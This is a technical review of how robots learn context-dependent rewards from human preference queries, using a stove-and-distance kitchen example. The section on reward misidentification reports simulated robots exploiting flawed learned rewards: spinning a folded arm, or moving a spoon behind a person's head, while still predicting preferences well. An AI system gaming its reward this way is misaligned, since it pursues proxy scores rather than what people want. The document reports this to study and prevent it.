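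Boutilier and colleagues' alternative, the *CP-net*, records conditional preferences. For each attribute, the person names its parents, which are the other attributes that can change her ranking of its values, and then ranks those values for each combination of the parents' values. In one of their examples, a diner wants red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup, so soup is the parent of wine. In the kitchen, heat would be the parent of distance, because the person prefers more distance when the stove is on but doesn't mind when it's off.

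These rankings hold only when everything else is equal. A CP-net can represent that farther is better beside a hot stove and that a direct path is better anywhere, but it doesn't rank a far, indirect path against a near, direct one. The robot has to choose between such paths, so it needs weights as well as conditions.

CP-nets are still useful for finding questions that reveal a dependence. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) use a *conflict pair*, meaning two questions that differ only in one context variable and get opposite answers. If the person picks "near" when the stove is cold and "far" when it is hot, and nothing else has changed, heat must be a parent of distance in the CP-net.

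They also calculate how many well-chosen, error-free answers are enough to identify any network of a given kind. For five attributes with two values each, the number is 5 if no preference depends on context, 10 if each attribute has at most one parent, and 80 if an attribute can depend on all the others. Some of the extra answers are needed even for people whose preferences never change with context, because a learner that allows for one possible parent has to check that an attribute's ranking holds in different contexts before it can rule out a parent.

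In machine learning, Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* defines a feature as *primary* if knowing its value alone changes the probability of the outcome, and *contextual* if it changes the probability only in combination with other features. In his example, the probability of class 1 is 44% when a primary feature has the value 1. It rises to 53% when a contextual feature also has the value 1, so the best guess switches to class 1.

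Each question offers a far option and a near option, placed left and right at random, and the outcome to predict is whether the person picks the left one. Stove heat alone doesn't help predict her choice, so heat is contextual. When the stove is on in 10% of questions, distance is primary, because she picks far only 19.5% of the time and knowing that the left option is far helps predict her choice. When the stove is on in half the questions, she picks far half the time, and distance becomes contextual too. In that case, an engineer who screened the features one at a time would discard both, although together they predict her answer 88% of the time. Turney argues that software should look for such combinations automatically, but he reports no experiments and concedes that checking every subset of features generally takes too much computation.

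### What one reward per context would cost

The most direct fix is to learn a separate set of weights for every context. Each simulated scene in the work of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues has three features and two context elements, such as stove heat and cup fullness. If each element has five levels, there are 25 contexts with three weights each, or 75 weights in total. Someone who answers 50 questions gives less than one answer per weight, and her answers about a warm stove don't help the robot learn the weights for a hot one.

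Many of these weights would be duplicates, because the fullness of the cup usually doesn't affect how far the hand should stay from the stove. If each feature depends on just one element, it needs five saliencies, one for each level. Three features then need 18 numbers: 15 saliencies and three weights for the trade-offs between features. Three of these numbers are redundant, because doubling a feature's saliencies and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. If the scene gains a third element with five levels, separate rewards need 375 weights instead of 75, while the version with saliencies still needs 18 numbers.

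Calibrated features depend on keeping the trade-offs separate from the saliencies, which also helps when priorities change. If the person is in a hurry today, the robot has to relearn only three weights instead of 75.

The reduction depends on each feature having only one relevant element. If the cup holds cooking oil, its fullness may well affect how far it should stay from a burner. That feature would then need 25 saliencies, raising the total from 18 to 38.

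### Adding the product by hand

An engineer who knows that heat changes the importance of distance can give the robot the product hd as an extra feature. The reward is still a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the program can sample weights and compute information gain as before, but it now treats hot and cold questions differently. This fully solves the problem when there is a single stove and the engineer already knows the rule.

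Learning the weights gets harder when the engineer doesn't know which products of features and state values to include. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues consider it unrealistic to list in advance which parts of a complex scene count as context. Multiplying each of their three features by each of the 23 numbers in a state gives 69 products. Including pairs of those numbers, to cover cases such as a hot stove with a person nearby, adds 759 more. Each product needs a weight, and the person has to answer enough questions to determine it.

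A product also assumes that the effect is linear in both heat and distance. If h can take values between 0 and 1, the term g·hd makes distance exactly half as important at half heat. A real stove may be harmless up to some temperature and dangerous above it, and past a certain distance a few more centimeters may make no difference. The engineer would have to build in those thresholds too.

### Using a more flexible reward

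A robot could instead learn the shape of the reward function from the answers. One popular tool is a *Gaussian process*, which represents a belief about a whole function. It starts by assuming that similar inputs have similar rewards, so each answer changes the estimates for the two options compared and, to a lesser extent, for similar options.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, combined a Gaussian process with information gain and tested it on a robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn which shots they liked from two features, speed and angle. A weighted sum of speed and angle can only favor extremes, such as the hardest shot or the one furthest to the right, so it can't pick out a target in the middle. After 15 questions per method,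 the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the person's other answers, compared with 62% for the weighted sum. On average, people rated the Gaussian process's final shot 6.9 out of 9 and the weighted sum's 3.4.

In simulation, the Gaussian process also learned better than a weighted-sum model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features. Of the simulation tests, this one is closest to the kitchen example, because a quadratic function can include products such as hd. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up later.

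However, a more flexible reward model only helps if heat is one of its inputs. A Gaussian process over only distance and directness still gives far one reward and near another, whether the stove is on or off. With the stove on in 10% of questions, it would learn the same wrong difference between those rewards as the weighted sum. Park and Collins, whose weighted-sum model stalled above 10% error, conclude that the reward model's flexibility limits what active questions can achieve. The choice of inputs also limits what they can achieve.

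If heat is an input, the Gaussian process can represent the dependence on it, and a program that chooses queries by information gain will ask about temperatures it hasn't covered. The best evidence that this works with real contexts comes from Baek and colleagues, who compared three Gaussian processes: a pooled one that ignored context, a separate one for each context, and a shared one with context as an input. In the simulations, which had five contexts, the shared model assumed a correlation between preferences of about 0.88 for neighboring contexts and about 0.14 for those at opposite ends of the range.

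The researchers then tested the models on recorded answers from nine healthy adults. Six used an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, and six used an elbow exoskeleton with different loads and amounts of prior exercise. For each context, the researchers fitted a reference model to all of a person's answers and measured how well each method matched it after the person had tried only five settings.

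| Correlation with the reference after five settings per context | Context ignored | One model per context | Context as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Elbow | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Separate models would have needed about eight settings per context for the ankle and six for the elbow to match the shared model. The shared model's advantage shrank as the data grew, and at 16 settings the separate models did better for the elbow. This is weak evidence against sharing, because the reference was itself a separate model for each context and the shared model still predicted people's unseen answers better.

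Sharing information across contexts hurt performance in simulations where preferences in neighboring contexts were mostly unrelated, and separate models did better. A stove could cause the same problem if the burner becomes dangerous abruptly at some temperature. A model that treats preferences as changing gradually will apply some of what it learned about a cool burner to one just past that threshold.

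In the same simulations, the pooled model, which ignores context, did better than the separate models when preferences changed smoothly and the program had tried only five settings per context. Its correlation with the true preferences was 0.57, compared with 0.44 for the separate models. With few answers, a model that is slightly wrong in every context can be more accurate than separate models that each have too little data. Ignoring context does more harm in the kitchen example because the preferred path reverses when the stove is turned on or off.

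Gaussian processes also become slow when there are many inputs. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues assume a small number of features and say that someone still has to design them. The engineer still has to suspect that heat matters, even without knowing how it changes the importance of distance from the stove.

### Asking about contexts as they come up

Another response is to show each situation in the questions as often as it occurs in daily life. If the stove is on 10% of the time, then 10% of the questions show it on, and the robot learns most about the situations it will meet most often. Tang and colleagues' analysis gives this some support, because questions that represent real use keep a wrong model's average error down. But if the robot's weights are fixed, learning from this mix of questions leads it to move past the stove even when the stove is hot.

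With the product term in the model, letting daily life set the mix of hot and cold questions no longer leads to the wrong answer, but learning is slow. The robot finds g by subtracting what it learned from cold questions from what it learned from hot ones, so the smaller group limits the precision. With 50 questions split evenly, the standard error on g is about 0.9. With 45 cold questions and 5 hot ones, it is about 1.5, and at that ratio the robot would need 2.8 times as many questions to match the even split.

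Das and colleagues prove a stronger result for very rare contexts. It applies to any learner that draws contexts uniformly at random from a pool, compares two actions of its choice in each, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and then takes the action with the highest learned reward. For some problems, with high probability, this learner ends up with a policy whose worst-case loss is a constant, meaning that in some context it falls short of the best action by a fixed amount.

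The proof constructs such a problem with N contexts, all alike except for one odd context. The reward has two weights. In the ordinary contexts, the two actions differ only in the first feature. In the odd context they also differ in the second, and the better action is worse on the first. If the learner asks T questions and T is much smaller than N, it will probably never draw the odd context. All its answers then concern the first feature, so it puts all the weight there and picks the wrong action in the odd context. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, or at least 90% with 1,000 contexts and 50 questions.

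The theorem shows that random sampling can fail on such problems, not that it usually does. The theorem also uses the worst loss over all contexts. In the constructed problem, the odd context comes up only once in a thousand times, so the average loss is tiny. Such a rare failure is a nuisance if it leads to an odd choice of route, but serious if it causes a burned hand or a fire.

Das and colleagues' own method chooses both the context and the two actions, always picking those for which the model's uncertainty is greatest. They prove that its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features the program has. If hd is not one of those features, the program's uncertainty is the same whether the stove is hot or cold, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

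Random questions can also miss a context that isn't rare. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained calibrated features on randomly drawn pairs of simulated states, with heat varying continuously. Although the model could represent the effect of heat, it failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. They attribute this to the random pairs missing important regions of the state space, and suggest active learning as one possible remedy.

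## Experiments in which models learn the wrong feature

A robot can learn the wrong rule even when stove heat is among its inputs and its reward model is flexible enough to use it, because several rules may fit the training data equally well. If the cup is full in every question about a hot stove, the person's answers fit a rule about whether the cup is full as well as a rule about heat. Researchers call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. To find out which rule a model has learned, they test it in situations where the rules give different answers.

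### A feature that matters only at a pedestrian crossing

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the same feature can be reliable in one context and spurious in another. Most early work on spurious features had treated each feature as always one or the other, and trained models to ignore the spurious ones. The paper's example is the speed of the car in the next lane. A self-driving car going straight shouldn't follow that car through a red light, and has no reason to slow down when it slows to turn left. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other driver may be braking for someone the self-driving car can't see.

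A model that always uses the neighbor's speed may run the light, or brake for no reason and get hit from behind, while one that always ignores it may hit the pedestrian. A small fixed weight on the neighbor's speed also fails, as a fixed weight on stove distance does.

Ghosal and colleagues' method has two stages. First, people mark which features a good decision should rely on in each of a small share of the training examples, and one model learns to predict these marks from the input. A second model then learns the task while the program scrambles or blanks out every feature predicted to be irrelevant, so the second model can't learn to depend on those features. The researchers ask people to mark features rather than list contexts because an expert who sees a crossing knows at once that the next car's speed matters, but might not think to list "pedestrian crossing" as a separate context.

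The analysis of the method uses a simple linear setting with two contexts, one common and one rare. One group of features predicts the label equally well in both. A second group predicts it better in the common context but tends to predict the wrong label in the rare one. Suppose the first group alone gives 84% accuracy, and γ, which controls how much better the second group is, equals 0.25. With unlimited data and a very rare second context, the formulas give ordinary training 99% accuracy in the common context and 35% in the rare one, which is worse than guessing. A model restricted to the first group gets 84% in both. The two-stage method approaches 99% in the common context as the marks become easier to predict. Its guarantee for the rare context is weaker and stays below 84%.

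Training a separate classifier for each context does well with unlimited data, but it can't use what the contexts have in common. Its error bound in the rare context is worse than the two-stage method's by a factor that scales as 1/√q, where q is the rare context's share of the data, so cutting q from 10% to 1% roughly triples it.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on a control task in which a program learns from demonstrations to drive a weak car up a hill. The right action depends on which way the car is already moving. They added noise to the car's speed reading on part of the track. The previous action helps reveal the car's direction there, but relying on it elsewhere makes the program drive worse.

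| Method | Average score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Never uses the previous action | −170.4 |
| Always has the previous action as an input | −194.0 |
| Tries out policies to find which inputs matter | −188.3 |
| Seeks out the states it is most uncertain about | −195.2 |
| Trains for the worst case, with the true contexts given | −188.3 |
| Two-stage method, with marks on 10% of the data | −139.5 |

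The two-stage score is 18% better than the next best, though the researchers describe their gains in control as around 15%. Seeking out uncertain states did no better than always using the previous action. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that a program can't estimate its uncertainty well unless someone specifies which contexts exist, but they did not test this explanation. The two-stage method also had people's marks while the uncertainty-based method had none, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing data by uncertainty would fail if the program had the same marks.

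The gains were smaller in the image and driving experiments. In the first, a model had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background was useful only when the bird itself was blurred or cropped, which happened in 5% of images. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 67% with ordinary training to 73% with the two-stage method. Worst-case training did equally well, but it needed the true context of every image, while the two-stage method needed marks on only 10%. In the second, a model predicted a car's path using data from the self-driving company Waymo, and people had marked which nearby road users mattered. The researchers deleted the irrelevant ones from the test scenes. The two-stage method cut the average error by 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774, although its first stage judged only 85% of road users correctly.

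These models all learned from labels, demonstrations or recorded drives rather than comparisons. Those sources give the right answer for a single case, while a preference query shows only which of two options the person prefers. Marking the features that matter is the method that carries over best to robot queries, because a person who does this in a few scenes gives the robot information it may not get from many ordinary examples. But a mark records only whether a feature matters, so it can't express that distance matters somewhat beside a warm stove and more beside a hot one.

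### Rewards that predict choices well but produce bad behavior

Similar failures occur when a robot does learn from comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards for three simulated robots. One had to touch a target with its arm, one to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and one to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A simulated user compared pairs of motions by their true reward, and each reward model learned from 52,326 pairs, far more than any person would compare. The researchers then let each robot practice until it scored well on its learned reward.

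| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training motions brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to use the signed difference between their positions. Say this difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimeters in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimeters behind. A reward that rises as this difference falls ranks every approach from the front correctly. But it is highest behind the person's head, so the robot moved the spoon there.

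The new pairs in the accuracy test came from the same kinds of motion as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. A robot that maximizes a reward searches for whatever scores highest, including states that never appeared in the questions. The target-touching robot folded its arm and spun fast. This behavior scored 45.0 under its learned reward, while a proper reach scored 3.4. Predicting a person's remaining answers is therefore a weak way to evaluate preference queries if those answers cover the same situations as the training questions.

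Tien and colleagues traced the spinning to *distractor features*, inputs that have no effect on the true reward. The reward for touching the target depends only on distance and effort, but the model also received joint speeds, and faster joints correlated slightly with higher reward in the training data. Performance got steadily worse with each distractor the researchers left in and improved drastically when they removed them all. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because spoon position does affect the true reward and the model had only learned its effect incorrectly.

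Leaving out a relevant feature hurt performance even more. When the learned reward for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward had all the relevant inputs. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was needed to learn what the person wanted but not to do the task.

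Park and Collins also found that missing features sharply raised the error in predicting simulated users' choices, whereas extra features raised it only a little. They recommend keeping features that are moderately likely to matter. Their result on extra features is consistent with that of Tien and colleagues, whose learned rewards also predicted choices well and failed only when a robot maximized them. An engineer who gives the kitchen robot all 23 numbers in its state avoids the worst mistake, which would be to leave out stove heat, but adds many possible distractors.

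The scratching task is most like the stove problem. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last touch and doesn't press too hard. Each condition matters only when the others hold. The reward model's inputs included all the numbers it needed, but it didn't learn the rule, even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and error-free answers. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened, which is like adding the product of heat and distance by hand. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple patterns in a few variables before it can find a rule that combines many. If so, a flexible model and plenty of comparisons may not be enough to solve the stove problem.

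Tien and colleagues tried collecting new answers as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten motions from the robot's latest behavior, compared them with each other and with the older motions, and retrained. The learned reward still predicted choices well, and the robot still behaved badly. But the program compared every available pair instead of picking the informative ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether better questions would have helped.

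Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested that next step in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. The water is therefore still after an agent reaches the goal and stops there, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. In the other three, the goal had its usual position or color in 90% of the training scenes but not in the test scenes.

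Choosing pairs by information gain gave a lower average score than standard preference learning in four of the six worlds, and volume removal did little better. With five runs per method, the differences were often too small to distinguish from chance. The averages depended on how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. The results may have been poor because the sampled reward models all valued still water, which would leave no disagreement for information gain to use in choosing pairs.

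Chen and colleagues got better results with a method that selects one motion at a time and has the person rank it against the motions already ranked. It had the highest average in five of the six worlds, though they say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The underlying problem also affects language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as examples of spurious factors in their reward models.

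### Active questions when the assumed model is wrong

In those grid worlds, the reward model could have represented the right rule. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined models that can't. The study simulated people comparing pairs of cases, much as participants in a real study had decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The program fitted a weighted sum to between 5 and 50 answers. It chose the pairs at random, by information gain, or by a simpler rule that picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict from its current model. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people.

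| How the simulated person departs from the assumptions | Active questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Weights change, 5 features | Information gain often recovers and does better |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Similar or worse |
| Decides by if-then rules, few features | Similar or worse |
| Decides by if-then rules, many features | Information gain slightly better after 30 answers |
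| The importance of a few features depends on others | Better after 30 answers |
| Uses features that the program lacks | Advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Makes random errors, mostly on close calls | Information gain better |
| Weights vary randomly from one answer to the next | About the same |

Active questions did clearly worse than random ones mainly when a person's weights changed late and there were many features, because the program had chosen its questions to suit the old weights. When the model was badly wrong, active questions usually did about as well as random ones.

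Only the fifth row resembles the stove example. In Keswani and colleagues' example, a patient's number of dependents counts for more if the patient is young, just as distance counts for more when the burner is hot. Active questions still helped when there were few such dependencies, but the researchers measured accuracy over 1,000 random comparisons, which can hide frequent errors in a rare context such as a hot stove.

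The results on changing weights may matter for robots too. If stove heat is missing from the reward model, a person who answers questions about a cold stove and then about a hot one will seem to have changed her mind. Some people's preferences also do change. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney study in which participants made 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants' weights shifted between sessions, and for some repeated comparisons their answers varied 10–18% of the time.

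### Asking which features people prefer

In all of these preference experiments, the person only said which option was better. If she also says why, her answer can directly rule out some of the competing explanations. In earlier work, Basu and colleagues asked people which feature was most responsible for a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), for example, the person chooses between two mushrooms and then says which she prefers on each feature, such as color or size. She then describes in her own words what mattered to her choice.

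The program trains on the overall choice and the feature choices together, with equal weight on each in the experiments. It also treats any feature she didn't mention as irrelevant to her choice, and creates new comparisons by swapping those features' values between the two options while keeping her answer. If she mentions two features out of six, swapping the other four in every combination can turn one answer into as many as 16 comparisons.

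Context determines whether those swaps are safe. Suppose the stove is off and the person picks the near, direct path because it is direct. Swapping the distances produces a comparison in which a far, direct path beats a near, indirect one, which is correct when the stove is off. But she mentioned neither distance nor stove heat. If the program treated both as irrelevant in every context, it could fill in any values for them and wrongly conclude that she would choose the near path beside a hot burner.

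Peng and colleagues rejected that broader assumption as less cautious. They swap only values that appear in the pair, so two scenes with a cold stove produce only more scenes with a cold stove. But their reward model has fixed weights, so a kitchen robot would still need a term for heat.

In simulation, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than learning from overall choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features and 20 reward functions. In that task, real people provided the descriptions, and the language model GPT-4 identified the features each one referred to.

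Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, split them into three groups of 12, and gave each person 30 mushroom questions. The full method again learned best. Participants who compared every feature found describing their preferences harder than those who made only overall choices (p = 0.02), and they took longer (p = 0.03). Those who also described what mattered reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration. An extra question is unlikely to make the task easier, and with 12 people per group this result may be chance. The participants were also applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can explain a preference that is already explicit, which is easier than working out how much they care about the distance to a stove.

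Other work uses the extra questions to address gaps in earlier teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for new demonstrations that focus on unclear features, and *Asking Smarter Questions* chooses comparisons for the same purpose.

### Learning from stated reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) lets the person give a reason in an ordinary sentence, without a list of features prepared in advance. The paper's example is a robot that must pick up a box large enough for toys. If every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, the person's choices fit "prefer large" and "prefer red" equally well. The person can resolve this ambiguity by adding "because the box is larger."

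Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each motion, each task description and each reason into a list of numbers of the same length, which one can picture as an arrow. A language model produces the arrows for the sentences and stays fixed, while a network learns to produce the arrows for the motions. A motion's reward is the dot product of its arrow with the task's arrow, so it is higher when the two point the same way. The program then takes these steps:

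1. Split the motion's arrow into a part that points along the reason's arrow and a remainder at right angles to it. The reward splits into two parts in the same way, and they add up to the total.
2. Train the part along the reason to predict the person's choice by itself, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Push the remainder to give both options the same reward. A looser version only requires the remainder to differ less between the options than the part along the reason does.
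4. Penalize the network if the part along the reason makes up too large a share of the total, so that the remainder keeps other information about the task.

If the red box scores 2 points more than the blue one, the second and third steps assign the whole difference to "larger" and none to the remainder, which could otherwise include the effect of color.

The researchers tested this with simulated robots that had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. In the test, they swapped the colors. The table gives the share of comparisons predicted correctly in the picking task after the swap, with the strict version of the third step.

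| Training data | No reasons | Reasons as an extra training target | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, numerical states | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Four tasks, numerical states | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 17% | 29% | 71% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 53% | 81% | 96% |

Before the swap, every method in the table got about 85% or more right. The model trained on images got only 17% after the swap because it was mostly following color, and so usually chose the wrong cube. ReCouPLe did worse than two other models on pulling with four tasks and numerical states. It got 86%, while the model without reasons and the one that used reasons as an extra target both got 91%.

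In the column without reasons, moving from two tasks to four raised accuracy from 60% to 71% with numerical states and from 17% to 53% with images. The additional tasks brought more comparisons as well as more variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Still, the model learned more about size from ordinary comparisons when color and size appeared in more varied situations. A robot learning about heat and distance needs similar variety in its questions.

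In a harder test, Hwang and colleagues made the background color a spurious feature and used four or five different reasons per task. After they swapped the backgrounds, the looser version of ReCouPLe predicted 79% and 90% of comparisons correctly in two pushing tasks, compared with 23% and 11% for models trained on each task without reasons. On a task that was new to the model, accuracy was 66% with the strict version and 55% without reasons.

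People wouldn't have to explain every answer. A model trained with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was 78% accurate in the picking task after the color swap, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. The researchers suggest that a program could choose when to ask for a reason, but they haven't tested this.

ReCouPLe learns from comparisons, so it is closer to robot queries than the two-stage method of Ghosal and colleagues. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks they always named the true cause. People may give vague reasons or leave out something they take for granted. The relevant feature is also fixed in the cube tasks, where size always matters and color never does. In the kitchen, "because it stayed away from the stove" is a true reason, but it doesn't mention that the stove was on, which is the condition the robot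 most needs to learn.

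## Asking about one feature across contexts: method and simulated tests

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues designed the contextual feature query to reveal conditions that people may omit when they state a reason. They posted the method as a preprint in June 2025 and presented it as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* in March 2026 at HRI, a human–robot interaction conference.

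The method has two stages. First, the person answers contextual feature queries, and the program trains one calibrated feature for each *base feature*, the version an engineer wrote without regard to context. Then the person answers ordinary preference queries about pairs of states, and the program fits one weight for each calibrated feature.

### What an answer about one feature teaches

The person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects one named feature, or that they are equal. If she makes no mistakes, three questions about stove distance are enough to teach the simple rule from the kitchen example.

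| State 1 | State 2 | Her answer | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, stove on | Far, stove on | State 2 | Distance matters beside a hot stove |
| Near, stove off | Far, stove off | Equal | Distance doesn't matter beside a cold stove |
| Far, stove on | Near, stove off | Equal | Far from a hot stove is as good as near a cold one |

Three of the four situations tie for best, and being near a hot stove is worse. Suppose the program gives the tied situations a value of 1 and the bad one a value of 0. Let h be 1 when the stove is on and d be 1 when the hand is far away. The calibrated feature is then f = 1 − h(1 − d). With a weight of 4 on this feature and 2 on directness, e, the reward is

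R = 4f + 2e = 4 − 4h + 4hd + 2e

The constant 4 cancels in every comparison, leaving the earlier reward with the product term hd and a weight of −4 on heat itself. This is the version in which a robot that can reach the knob turns the stove off. The third question in the table reveals the weight on heat because it compares two temperatures.

Questions about distance reveal only the part of a person's dislike of a hot burner that she connects with distance. If she also objects to wasting gas, her answers won't show it, and the robot needs another feature.

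Researchers used questions about features to train classifiers and to teach robots skills before Basu and colleagues used them to learn rewards. An answer to that earlier kind of question, such as "the distance from the stove", identifies what decided one choice, but not how the importance of distance changes as the stove heats up. The contextual feature query holds the feature fixed and varies the situation.

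### How the program learns a calibrated feature

Real distances and temperatures vary continuously, so three questions are not enough in practice. Each calibrated feature is a small neural network with three layers of 32 units. It takes the base feature's value and the full state, and returns one positive number that should be higher when the person considers the feature better respected. No one has to specify which of the state's 23 numbers are context, but the network has to learn to ignore the irrelevant ones.

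To train the network, the program puts its output into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward. It then adjusts the network to make a *loss*, a measure of how badly the network fits the answers, as small as possible. The standard loss for a choice, and the standard way to count a tie as half a vote for each state, are

choice loss = −log P(chosen state over the other)

tie loss = −½ log P(state 1 over state 2) − ½ log P(state 2 over state 1)

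The method combines them as

total loss = [sum of choice losses + 10 × sum of tie losses + 0.0001 × sum of squared outputs] / number of answers

The two kinds of answer shift the network's values in different directions. In the table, the gap is the network's value for state 1 minus its value for state 2.

| Gap | Loss if the answer is "state 1" | Loss if the answer is "equal", times 10 |
|---|---|---|
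| −1 | 1.31 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 11.3 |

A choice pushes the two values apart, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A tie pulls them together, and the factor of 10 makes this pull strong. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38 for a choice but raises it by 1.2 for a tie. So when the person rates near and far hand positions as equal beside a cold stove, training strongly pushes the feature toward being flat there, and a flat feature has no influence on the robot's choice.

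Without the last term, a few consistent answers could push the values apart indefinitely. After training, the program puts the features on a common scale by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, using its lowest and highest values during training. A feature's weight in the second stage is then the difference in reward between its worst and best values.

In that second stage, the program freezes the networks and fits a weighted sum:

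R = θ₁ × calibrated feature₁ + θ₂ × calibrated feature₂ + θ₃ × calibrated feature₃

The second stage fits a sum with only three weights. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that ties helped when training the features but not when fitting this sum, so in this stage the program skips any tied pair and presents another. This makes the count of preference queries slightly too low, since about 4% of their test pairs were ties on average.

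### A simulated person's view of the stove

To check what the program had learned, the researchers needed simulated users with known answers. They wrote a formula for how each feature should depend on context. For the stove, φ is the distance from hand to burner and c is the heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The true calibrated feature is 1 if c = 0, and otherwise

(φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. At a distance of 0.5 and heat of 0.1, for example, the formula gives 2.25 + 1.62 − 3 = 0.87. At a heat of 0.5 it gives −0.25, which becomes 0.

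| Distance φ | Heat 0 | Heat 0.1 | Heat 0.5 | Heat 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the stove off, every distance is equally good. With the stove barely warm, a moderate distance is nearly as good as a large one, and at full heat only the largest distance is fully satisfactory. Besides multiplying distance by a saliency, the formula changes the point at which the hand is far enough away, which a single product term hd can't do.

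Many random questions about this feature compare two states with the same value. If distances and temperatures were spread evenly, about half of all states would have a value of 0 and another 18% a value of 1, so roughly 30% of random pairs would tie. In most of these ties, both states would show a hand much too close to a hot burner.

### The scenes, the simulated users and the baselines

The researchers built three tabletop scenes with three features each.

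| Scene | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted block | Height above the table; distances to stove and laptop | Block weight, stove heat |
| Cup | Tilt of the cup; distances to stove and laptop | Cup fullness, stove heat |
| Utensil | Pointing at the person; distances to stove and person | Utensil sharpness, stove heat |

For each scene, the researchers generated 10,000 states by putting the robot's hand at random reachable points above the table and drawing the two context values at random between 0 and 1. They used 80% of the states for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the whole experiment with six random seeds. For every method, the program drew pairs at random from the training states in both stages. The researchers left active selection of pairs to future work.

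Each simulated user's priorities were three weights, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes 125 combinations, and the researchers held out ten for the final test. Some combinations describe people who would like a full cup close to their laptop. Such preferences are odd, but they don't make the test easier. The simulated users answered by the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality coefficient of 20. If two states differed by 0.1 on the relevant scale, the user picked the better one 88% of the time, which is probably more reliable than a real person would be. If they differed by 0.2, the user picked the better one 98% of the time. When the difference was 0.01 or less, the user answered "equal".

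The baselines used *multi-task learning*, in which a program learns several related tasks at once so that what they share may help with a new one. Each task was one set of priorities. A shared network turned the state into seven numbers, and each set of priorities had its own weights on those numbers. The researchers trained versions with 1, 10, 25 and 50 sets of priorities. To learn a new person's priorities, the program attached a small new network to the shared one and trained both on that person's answers.

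The baselines were given answers to as many earlier questions as the new method was, but their questions were ordinary preference queries. From 100 questions, a baseline with 50 sets of priorities got two answers per set, and one with 10 sets got ten per set.

Answers under many sets of priorities are harder to collect in practice than in simulation. A program can easily answer as 50 different people, but a household robot would have to find 50 people or ask one person to pretend to have each set of priorities. The first stage of the calibrated-feature method needs only one person.

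### Accuracy after five and ten answers

In the first experiment, only one feature depended on context, and the calibrated-feature method asked all 100 of its earlier questions about that feature. In the second, all three features depended on context, and it asked 100 questions about each. The researchers then taught each method the ten held-out sets of priorities and checked how often it predicted the better of two random test states. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each baseline figure in the table is for whichever multi-task version did best in that case.

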